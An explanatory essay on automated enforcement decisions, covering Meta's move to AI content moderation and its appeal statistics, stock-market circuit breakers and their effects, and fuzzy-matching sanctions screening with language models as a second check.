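In March 2026 Meta announced it would let more advanced AI systems make many more of these decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, they caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%.

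The average gain is smaller. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, published by heise, cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that Meta found language models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. If wrongful removals fell by the same 13%, about 9 removals in 100 would be mistaken instead of 10. That would be a cheap improvement, but human review would still be necessary.

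The models had by then replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and that Meta was making it mainly to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and pointed to better quality. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast. One told the newspaper that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them without telling the user, and that there was too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

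The claimed gains are harder to rely on for two reasons. First, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so any test of one model would need repeating on the other. Second, Meta has begun using AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring model misses the same violations as the enforcing model, the figures will understate how much remains. Having people regularly judge samples of content would guard against this.

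In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. This seems a reasonable condition for replacing people on such a scale, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether "13% fewer errors" holds in, say, Amharic.

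Meta says that people will keep making the most serious decisions. For example, people will make the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account, and they will inform law enforcement when the law requires it. This is sensible, because both decisions can change someone's life. Even people find it hard to judge whether to report someone to the police, as OpenAI's decision not to alert police about one user showed.

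The first safeguard applies only after a ban, and only if the user appeals. Meta has not promised that a person will approve a ban beforehand. The scope of the second safeguard is unclear because Meta doesn't say whether a person checks each report of child sexual exploitation it sends to the US clearing house for such reports. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2 million of these reports in the third quarter of 2025, or about 22,000 a day.

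### Why appeals can't reveal the overall error rate

Facebook's figures for the European Union in the first half of 2025 show how much the outcome of appeals varies:

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
| Adult nudity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
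| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |

It is tempting to conclude from the last row that Facebook gets 35% of its removals wrong. But people decide whether to appeal, and those who know that they broke no rule have more reason to do so. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly removed posts whose owners appeal, and c the share of rightly removed posts whose owners appeal. If every appeal gets the right answer, then

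share of appeals that succeed = ea / [ea + (1 − e)c].

The share of appeals that succeed can vary even when a platform's accuracy stays the same. For example, a platform might have an error rate of 10%, with 30% of wrongly treated users appealing. If 3% of correctly treated users also appeal, 53% of appeals succeed. If 10% of them appeal, only 25% succeed.

We can use the formula in reverse to make a rough estimate for Facebook. If 10% of the EU removals were wrong, as Meta's later global figure suggests, then Facebook removed about 2.4 million items by mistake. It restored 786,000 after appeals. That would be about a third of the wrongly removed items, and users would have appealed about 7% of the correct removals. The estimate suggests that most people who wrongly lose a post never get it back, but it could be well off because it mixes two periods and treats every restoration as the correction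 of a mistake.

Software removed nearly all the nudity, and appeals over nudity succeeded far more often than appeals over hateful conduct. Software may be bad at judging nudity, or people punished for hateful conduct may often object to the rule itself and appeal with little chance of winning. The success rate of appeals alone is therefore weak evidence that nudity deserves more attention. It probably does, though, because Facebook also restored about 8 nudity items for every 100 it removed, compared with 2 or 3 for hateful conduct.

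Disputes that reach an outside body are an even more selective sample. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision before an independent organisation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, published in May 2026, covers more than 24,000 disputes received in a year. In the nearly 3,000 cases where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

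Most of those cases were complaints that a platform had left something up. The Centre disagreed with 63% of the decisions to leave a post up and 52% of the decisions to remove one. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three campaigning organisations that look for hate speech, and they won 68% of the time. These groups are good at finding violations that platforms miss, which is valuable, but the posts they report are unlikely to be typical.

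The Centre also issued 7,378 decisions in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days. Adding them to the cases the Centre reviewed would raise the apparent rate of disagreement to 88%, which would be misleading because nobody had looked at the posts in the default cases.

The way to estimate an overall error rate is to have careful reviewers rejudge a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts alone. Appeals are much better for finding a particular fault, and the platform should have found one when 98% of appeals over the Colombian cartoon succeeded.

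### Losing a whole account

A wrongly removed post is usually a small loss, but a ban can take away someone's photographs, contacts and income at once. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception, and a week later it rejected Hanson's appeal with the words "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin (2026) recounts the case in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, drawing on a New York Times investigation.

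The accusation behind a ban can also be worse than losing the account. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

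Meta replied that older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper raised, and that its new tools make fewer mistakes. That is a fair answer to the charge that language models are worse than the older tools, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on disabled accounts, unless human review happens only at a later stage or had not yet been introduced. In any case, EU law forbids platforms from leaving such appeals to machines alone.

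These stories don't show how common wrongful bans are, but Facebook reverses a large number of bans. It closed 108.7 million accounts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. Nearly all the closures were for breaking its account integrity rules, and most of the accounts were presumably fake. Account owners made 3.8 million appeals and got 861,537 accounts back, or almost 4,800 a day. That is under 1% of the closures, so the software may be very accurate overall and still shut out many real people.

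The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments when it took its first case about a permanent ban, mostly from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. Others had lost their accounts after someone broke into them. People who write to the Board about bans are also self-selected, but their complaints match what the newspaper found.

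Independent review has so far done little for banned users. The Oversight Board's rules don't let them appeal, and its first case about a ban came from Meta. Appeals Centre Europe accepts account cases, but not those that involve hacking or child sexual abuse material, which excludes some of the people with the strongest grievances. It received more than 5,000 eligible account disputes but could review fewer than 150, because the platforms rarely sent it the content. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it reviewed. The remaining users could at best get a default decision, which the platform is free to ignore.

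The case that the Oversight Board did decide shows that bans can also come too late. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers twice showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta failed to review either threat quickly, and closed the account only after the journalist complained through employees she knew. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but the account still had too few strikes for an automatic ban. The Board agreed with the permanent ban. Counting strikes is easy to automate, but a platform that relies on the count can treat a dangerous person as a minor offender for a long time.

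The Board also criticised the lack of any option for very serious violations between a permanent ban and letting strikes accumulate, and suggested a long temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors. It asked Meta to let users explain their appeals in writing and to prioritise human review in borderline cases. Because a suspension is temporary, software could impose one at once when a threat looks credible, and a person could then decide whether to make it permanent. Even a week offline would be costly for a business like the Hansons', so the platform would need a deadline for that decision and enough staff to meet it.

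## Do automatic trading halts calm markets?

Automatic trading halts give buyers time to come forward after a sharp fall, but it is less clear that they steady prices once trading resumes. They may deepen a fall if the threshold for a halt is too close to the market's ordinary movements. China introduced automatic halts in January 2016 and abolished them soon after they stopped trading on two of the first four days.

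### How a US halt starts and ends

The United States adopted trading halts, also called circuit breakers, after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The current rules measure the fall in the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies, from the previous day's close. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the rules. US exchanges and advisers from large trading firms wrote it at the request of the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

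| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

Before the market opens, a computer system calculates the index values that are 7%, 13% and 20% below the last close. From 9:30 a.m. it checks the index every second. If the index falls 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, and each exchange halts trading in the shares listed on it, more than 9,000 across all exchanges. The options exchanges also halt trading. Investors can generally still enter and cancel orders during the halt. After 15 minutes, each share's main exchange holds an auction, which matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price, and then normal trading resumes.

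A separate system covers individual shares by setting a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5%, 10% or 20% either side, and wider for very cheap shares. A share that has averaged $100 and has a 5% band can trade only between $95 and $105. If quotes stay beyond a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a share that falls slowly can lose far more than 5% in an afternoon without a halt.

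Both systems have a public numeric trigger, and nobody has to decide whether anyone did something wrong. The halt has a short fixed length, except after a 20% fall, and ends automatically. These features make a halt much easier to automate than a Facebook ban. A mistaken halt stops trading for 15 minutes and leaves no mark on anyone's record. Some developers also use a numeric trigger to stop an AI agent after repeated blocks.

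A halt can still be a mistake. It is meant to interrupt panic or a breakdown in trading, but the trigger depends only on how far prices have fallen, and bad news can also make prices fall. Someone who urgently needs cash to repay a loan may lose a lot by waiting.

### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% trigger stopped the US market four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
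|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appear to have calmed the market without doing harm. The evidence that the halts worked mechanically is strong. Trading in all shares stopped promptly, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so buyers and sellers were still taking part.

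The evidence that the halts calmed markets is weaker. Volatility, or how much prices jump around, fell quickly after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the group notes that the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile, so prices might have settled anyway. The group also concludes that volatility returned to January levels, but its detailed analysis shows that this was largely true only of exchange-traded products, such as funds that investors trade like shares. The volatility of other shares settled at about its level for the rest of that turbulent spring.

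The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reached a similar conclusion from detailed trading data. It compared shares near the bottom of the S&P 500 with others just outside the index and found little difference between them. In both groups, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. However, firms that stand ready to buy and sell became more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single shares.

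Most of these studies compare the market before and after a halt, so they can't show what would have happened without one. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, like the study of New York's speed cameras. It found that halts increased volatility immediately after trading reopened. They also widened the spread, the gap between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers, which makes trading more expensive. But the halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The paper concludes that they helped stabilise the market, despite worsening conditions at first.

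That conclusion is plausible, because buyers matter more than narrow spreads when prices are falling fast. But it deserves some caution, because a market-wide halt stops trading in every US share at once, which makes it hard to find a fair comparison group.

Halts may also have benefits that don't show up in prices. Kodres points out in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that a pause lets the exchanges' systems catch up with a backlog of trades. If investors doubt that their orders will go through, they panic more. A pause also gives the clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in futures markets, time to check that their members can pay and to demand more collateral.

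### Halts in single shares

European exchanges halt individual shares far more often than the United States halts its whole market, so researchers have more halts to study in Europe. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper for the European Union's markets regulator, examined halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments. After a halt, volatility was significantly lower, spreads were wider, and prices absorbed new information as well as before.

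Many of these shares trade on several exchanges, and a halt on the main one did not require the others to halt. Trading on the others nearly stopped anyway, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a price. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" halt. An exchange can therefore in effect stop trading on exchanges it has no authority over.

After each trading suspension, the London Stock Exchange adds a random delay of up to 30 seconds before normal trading resumes, so some halts last longer than others by chance. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) used halts from July and August 2011 to measure how this extra time affected later trading. When a share was falling, a longer halt made its later trading worse, with noisier prices for the same amount of trading. When it was rising, the length made no clear difference. Because the delays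 were random, this is good evidence that the extra seconds did harm when shares were falling, but it can't show whether a short halt is better than none.

To see how halts affect other shares, Brugler and Linton compared cases where a share triggered a halt with cases where it very nearly did. Halting a falling share improved trading in other companies from the same industry. Halting a rising one made trading in other shares noisier. A halt may therefore be useful even if it doesn't help the halted share, because it can keep problems from spreading to others.

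### Do halts pull prices towards them?

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, and their selling can push the price down to the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the effect is strong, halts partly cause the problem they are meant to prevent.

*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a model by the finance professor Hui Chen and three co-authors in which the prospect of a halt makes the market more volatile. Investors cannot sell their shares during a halt, even if bad news arrives. Holding shares therefore becomes riskier as a halt gets more likely, so some investors sell early. Others will buy those shares only at a lower price. The lower price brings the market closer to the trigger, which makes a halt still more likely and gives the remaining investors more reason to sell.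 In the model, volatility rises faster and faster as the market nears the trigger, and the mere existence of the halt rule generally lowers share prices.

Chen and his co-authors then looked for this pattern in trading of S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index, from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to the nearest trigger, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the trigger, as the model predicts. Brugler and Linton likewise found that London share prices became more volatile near their limits.

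Serious bad news would produce much the same pattern, because it moves the market closer to the trigger and makes prices more volatile at the same time, whether or not anyone fears a halt. The acceleration near the trigger is better evidence than the rise itself, but a worsening crisis could cause that too.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the 7% and 13% triggers had no magnet effect. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 and then turned back. On all four days with a halt, the index later fell below the level at which trading had stopped, which the group took as a sign that 7% did not attract prices. This second argument is weak, because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges has better evidence against the effect. It found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the March halts.

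Kodres interprets the same days differently, noting that prices fell quickly and that the decline seemed to speed up as it approached 7%. On 16 March the index's loss passed 7% one second after the opening, so any rush to sell that morning must have happened in overnight trading.

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found inconsistent results across nearly three decades of research. Market-wide halts are so rare that most studies had to use individual shares or futures. Many early studies also relied on daily prices, which can't show a rush that lasts a few minutes. Rules also differ between exchanges, so a result from Taiwan may not apply in New York. The magnet effect is probably real in some markets, but there is little evidence that it matters much at the US trigger of 7%.

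### Thresholds that were too tight

China's halt had two stages. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The rules took effect on 1 January 2016, when the market was already under stress, and a halt occurred on the first trading day. Once the index had fallen 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. Guillaumie and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that investors rushed to sell while they could.

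The United States had made a similar mistake. Its first rule, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a much smaller percentage, so the rule tightened without anyone deciding to tighten it. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in early 1997, but by 27 October that was a fall of only 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour that afternoon. When it resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit a second trigger, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence that trading had been breaking down.

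The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%, which was too high. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny, but the market-wide halt never applied. The present thresholds and the bands on single shares are a response to that day.

Chen argues that the threshold for a halt should depend on how volatile a market normally is. If daily price changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the market would lose 5% or more on about 1 trading day in 44, or five or six times a year. With a standard deviation of 1%, such a loss would almost never happen. Real markets have extreme days far more often than a bell curve predicts, but a 5% fall can still be an emergency in one country and a fairly ordinary bad day in another. In the United States, the S&P 500 fell 7% below the previous close on only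 16 days between 1962 and early 2021.

South Korea has a lighter measure than a full trading halt, called a sidecar, which suspends orders from automated trading programs for five minutes, typically after share-price futures move 5%. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the main market had 49 of these pauses by late September 2026, or about one every four trading days. It had 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. The rules date from 2001, and the trigger is the same whether the market is in trouble or simply adjusting to news.

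Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports that on two consecutive days in July, shares kept falling after a sidecar, a five-minute pause, until a full circuit breaker stopped the market. Critics say that orders build up during the pause and then flood in. Others see the falls as an inevitable correction after a long boom, in which case no pause would have stopped them. The United States abandoned its own sidecar in 1999. Hong Kong instead allows trading in a share to continue for five minutes, but only within a price band.

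### When hundreds of shares stop separately

The bands on single US shares caused a different problem on 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and the bands halted trading in hundreds of shares and exchange-traded funds, many of them more than once. Professional traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this reliably while some funds or shares were halted, and many funds sold for much less than their holdings were worth.

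Each halt followed a sensible rule, but hundreds of halts together produced a bad result because the prices of the shares and funds depended on each other. The market-wide halts of March 2020 avoided most of this problem by stopping all trading at once. Across all four days, only four S&P 500 shares were already halted individually when the market stopped.

The way trading restarts also seems to matter. In March 2020, some exchanges extended a fund's reopening auction if the price would otherwise have been too far from a reference value. Funds with this protection were less likely to be halted again in the next half hour than funds without it. The protection might not explain the whole difference, because the exchanges may have listed different kinds of funds. Nasdaq has since adopted it.

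### The sell-off of November 2026

The US market-wide halt, which requires a 7% fall in the S&P 500, was almost certainly not triggered in the November 2026 sell-off. The index closed down 4.36% on 5 November, its largest daily fall since 4 April 2025, according to the Japanese report *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It fell 3.7% on 20 November, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (NPR, 2026). Closing prices can hide a halt, as on 18 March 2020, when the index recovered to close only 5.2% down, but a 7% fall would have been conspicuous. The fall of about 6% on 4 April 2025 did not trigger a halt either.

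Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, reported that by 20 November the index was more than 10% below its record. A fall of that size in one day would have halted trading, but the rule measures each day's fall from the previous day's close, so a decline spread over many days doesn't trigger it. This is reasonable, because a 15-minute pause would do little for investors who have had two weeks to think.

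On 6 November, a sell-off pushed South Korea's main index down more than 8% within minutes of the opening, triggering a 20-minute trading halt. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

### What people still do

People prepare for a halt even though software starts it. On each of the four days in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached 7%, and kept it open until every share was trading again. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the main share-price futures trade, relied on this call because it did not receive the automatic alerts. Its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute after each trigger, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes.

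About 5,000 options trades went through after the four halts had begun, and the options exchanges cancelled them under their rules on obvious errors. Cancelling a trade takes a profit away from someone, so it is closer to a sanction than the halts were.

Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish automatic halts from suspensions that a regulator orders when it suspects insider trading, market manipulation or inaccurate information. The regulator needs evidence for such a suspension, and 15 minutes would rarely be enough to gather it.

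People also choose the thresholds, and the March 2020 halts exposed a problem with one of them. Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures had already hit their overnight limit of 5%, below which they could not trade, so investors couldn't tell whether shares were likely to open 5% or 7% down. The Chicago exchange has since widened that limit to 7%, and it now reopens futures five minutes before shares so that investors have a price to go by.

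Chen would go further and have regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a large fall doesn't prove that a market has stopped working. He saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the trigger in March 2020, so it might have been fine without the halts. But a test for disorder would be harder to automate and harder for investors to predict. It seems better to keep the simple numerical trigger for decisions that must happen within a second, and to use evidence of disorder to review whether it is set at the right level.

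Longer trading hours will make the work left to people harder. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that the exchange NYSE Arca was to begin trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, with temporary volatility protections and revised halt rules. EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* reports that the New York Stock Exchange plans those limits for a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Fewer people trade at night, so a single large order can move a price further, and the exchanges will need overnight staff who can join a call and cancel a bad trade.

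## Why does sanctions screening stop so many innocent customers?

Sanctions screening stops so many innocent customers because banks search for names, and many people have nearly the same name as someone on a sanctions list. According to EU figures, about 499 of every 500 cross-border instant payments that banks rejected after screening involved nobody on a list. Banks accept this because missing a listed person can bring a fine even if the bank was not careless, while delaying the wrong customer costs the bank very little. A payment caught by screening often waits until a person clears it, whereas a trading halt usually ends automatically after a few minutes.

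### From a government list to a stopped payment

People decide once whether to put someone on a sanctions list, and every bank then has to work out, using software, whether that person is one of its customers. British financial sanctions come from the UK government or the United Nations. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office publishes the list, and the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, can fine those who breach an asset freeze, which bars everyone from handling a listed person's money or giving them more. This duty applies to everyone in the country and to British companies anywhere in the world, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, fined Starling Bank.

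*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is a form of flag review. Software compares each customer with the sanctions list and raises an alert for every entry that looks similar enough. An analyst then compares the names and dates of birth, and either clears the customer or passes the case to an investigator.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American sanctions list. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) advises companies to do their own research first. Unless the match is exact or they have other evidence, they should talk to OFAC before blocking anything. OFAC does not count a matching surname alone as a valid match. This advice is sensible, but a bank that follows it still has to investigate every alert.

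### How a computer compares two names

Looking only for identical names would miss too much, because clerks make typing errors and a name from another alphabet can have several correct spellings. Banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two names are and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. A simple version counts how many characters you would have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into the other:

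similarity = 100 × (1 − changes / characters in the longer name).

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compares NPC International, a name on the US sanctions list, with NVC International, an invented company that is not on it. The names differ in one of 17 characters, so their similarity score is 100 × (1 − 1/17), or about 94. Mistyping one letter of the listed company's name would produce the same score.

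| Name on the payment | Whose name it is | Score | Threshold of 90 | Threshold of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPC International | Listed company | 100 | Stopped | Stopped |
| NPC Internatonal | Listed company, with a typing error | 94 | Stopped | Missed |
| NVC International | Innocent company | 94 | Stopped by mistake | Let through |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 95 clears the innocent company but misses the mistyped one. No threshold can separate the two, because both names are one letter away from the name on the list. The bank needs other information, such as an address.

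Abbreviations cause more trouble. By the same formula, "Mellat Ins. Co." scores only 54 against the listed Mellat Insurance Company, while the unrelated "Mellot Insurance Corp." scores 79. Banks can fix much of this by having the software write out common abbreviations before comparing names. Other formulas ignore word order or give more weight to the start of a name.

People's names are harder to match, especially when they were first written in another alphabet. Huyut created artificial customers from the UK and EU lists and gave 200 of them Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those with the Turkish spellings.

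Regulators have found the same weakness in banks' own systems. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2026), tested 17 firms with names from official lists. Most did well when the spelling was exact. When the regulator slightly altered names or birth dates, only seven firms did well at screening customers and five at screening payments. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) found that in British tests, 90% of alerts on exact names identified the right party, compared with 75% when the spelling varied slightly.

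A sanctions filter can stop thousands of innocent people and still miss many of the people it is meant to find. These misses are easy to measure, because anyone can run names from a public sanctions list through a filter and count how many it fails to flag.

### How many alerts are false

The European Commission's *Instant Payments* (2022) reports that providers rejected 9.4% of cross-border instant payments in euros because of screening, and that 99.8% of those rejections were wrong. These payments have to arrive within seconds, so nobody has time to check an alert. At those rates, a provider handling 100,000 such payments would reject 9,400 of them, and about 19 of those rejections would be correct.

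The 9.4% is a worst case, since providers reported rates as low as 0.4%. Both figures come from what the industry told the Commission. But 99.8% is believable when real matches are so rare, as in the example of the imaginary bank's filter.

The pattern is similar in Britain, where the FCA found that 95% of firms that screen had not identified a single true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had identified none among their payments. At those firms, either every alert was false or someone dismissed a real one.

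When Starling Bank rechecked its 3.5 million customers in February 2023, it got about 48,000 alerts. It then rechecked about 4 million past payments and got 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments. Clearing the payment alerts at five minutes each would take around 66,000 hours, a year's work for about 40 people. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms also tend to become less careful.

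The EU has since required providers of instant payments to compare their own customers with its sanctions lists at least once a day, and immediately after new sanctions take effect, as FIN-FSA explains. The Commission proposed this to replace screening each transaction, according to EUbusiness. It seems a clear improvement, because a bank knows its customers' birth dates and has seen their documents, while a payment message may contain little more than a name. Analysts can also investigate an alert without delaying a payment. The main risk is that each bank now depends on the other bank to check that bank's customers properly.

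### Who pays for a mistake

British liability for sanctions breaches is strict, so OFSI can fine a bank without showing that it knew or suspected anything. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) describes how a listed person opened an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, in February 2023 with a British passport that spelled the name slightly differently from the list. The screening software raised no alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383. OFSI set the penalty at £320,000, then halved it because the bank's parent company had reported the breach promptly.

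The bank was partly at fault. A separate check for politicians and other prominent people did flag the customer. The reviewer found the sanctions but wrongly concluded that Britain had lifted them, when only the EU had. Of the £76,000 paid into the account, £75,000 arrived between the day of that review and the day the bank restricted the account. OFSI considers a bank's conduct when it sets the size of a penalty, so good systems can reduce it but can't rule it out.

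A bank also can't protect itself by choosing a threshold that the authorities consider reasonable. OFAC's public search tool, *Sanctions List Search*, has a slider for the threshold, but OFAC doesn't recommend any setting, and using the tool doesn't limit anyone's liability.

A small calculation shows where this leads. Let p be the chance that a customer is really the listed person, F the bank's expected loss if it misses one, and c the cost of checking an alert. If the bank considers only its own money, it should check whenever pF is greater than c, or

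p > c / F.

Suppose a check costs £5 and a miss costs £160,000. The bank should then stop anyone with more than a 1 in 32,000 chance of being on the list. If each wrongful stop also costs the customer £50, and the bank has to repay it, the cut-off rises to about 1 in 2,900. The bank would then let through customers whose chance of being a match lies between the two figures.

Apart from the penalty, these numbers are only illustrations.

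The expected loss is much smaller if regulators discover few of the misses. A listed person with access to money may also do more harm than the fine reflects, which would justify a very cautious threshold. But the customer's loss should count too, and the bank currently has little reason to consider it. Comparing banks' thresholds before and after Britain introduced strict liability would be a good test of how much the incentive matters.

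An American case shows how little a false match can cost the company that makes it. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders a product that warned them if an applicant might be on OFAC's list. The product compared only first and last names, according to the US Supreme Court's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California, and learned that he couldn't have credit because his name was on a "terrorist list", as the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021) reports. His wife bought the car in her name instead, according to the Federalist Society, a legal organisation.

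Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeal court cut to $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that most of them had no right to sue in federal court, because TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of their reports to anyone else (*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a plain-language summary). This has some logic, since no one has yet lost a loan over a label that nobody sees. But it also means that a company can attach a terrorism warning to thousands of files without even comparing birth dates, and be held liable in federal court only for those it sends out.

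Starling Bank made the opposite mistake and screened customers against too few names. From July 2017, a wrong setting meant that its software compared them only with the 39 people on the sanctions list, out of 3,088, who had British citizenship or residency. The bank had no procedure for testing the system. It discovered the fault in January 2023, when a review found that the software had raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months. At least one listed person had opened an account. The FCA fined Starling £29 million for this and for opening accounts for more than 49,000 high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

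True matches are so rare that a bank can't tell from their absence whether its filter is broken. Missing false alarms revealed the fault in Starling's filter. Testing it every week with a few names from the sanctions list would have exposed the fault years earlier, at almost no cost.

### Language models as a second check

A person can dismiss many false alerts at a glance. Allen and Hatfield, who work at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether a language model could do the same, using 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each one with an identical copy, a clearly different entry, a plausible variant of the same name or address, and a similar one that belonged to somebody else, which made 2,756 pairs. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write the variants, then tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families.

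The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best standard method and detected 11% more true matches, on average across thresholds from 80 to 95. The smaller models cut false positives by 80% and detected just as many matches. The threshold mattered much less, because the models gave most pairs a score near 0 or 100.

The larger models were much slower, though, taking about three minutes to compare 400 pairs, while the standard methods took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose screening in tiers. The program first looks for an exact match, then calculates a fuzzy score. It dismisses pairs that score below 45, accepts those above 98 as matches and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using the fastest models halved it again.

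These results are promising, but the test was easier than real screening. It left out personal names and used only countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet. Half the pairs in the test were true matches, whereas true matches are extremely rare in practice. If a bank has 499 false alerts for each real one, a 92% reduction still leaves about 40 false alerts for each real one. The bank would have far fewer alerts to review, but nearly every customer it stopped would still be innocent.

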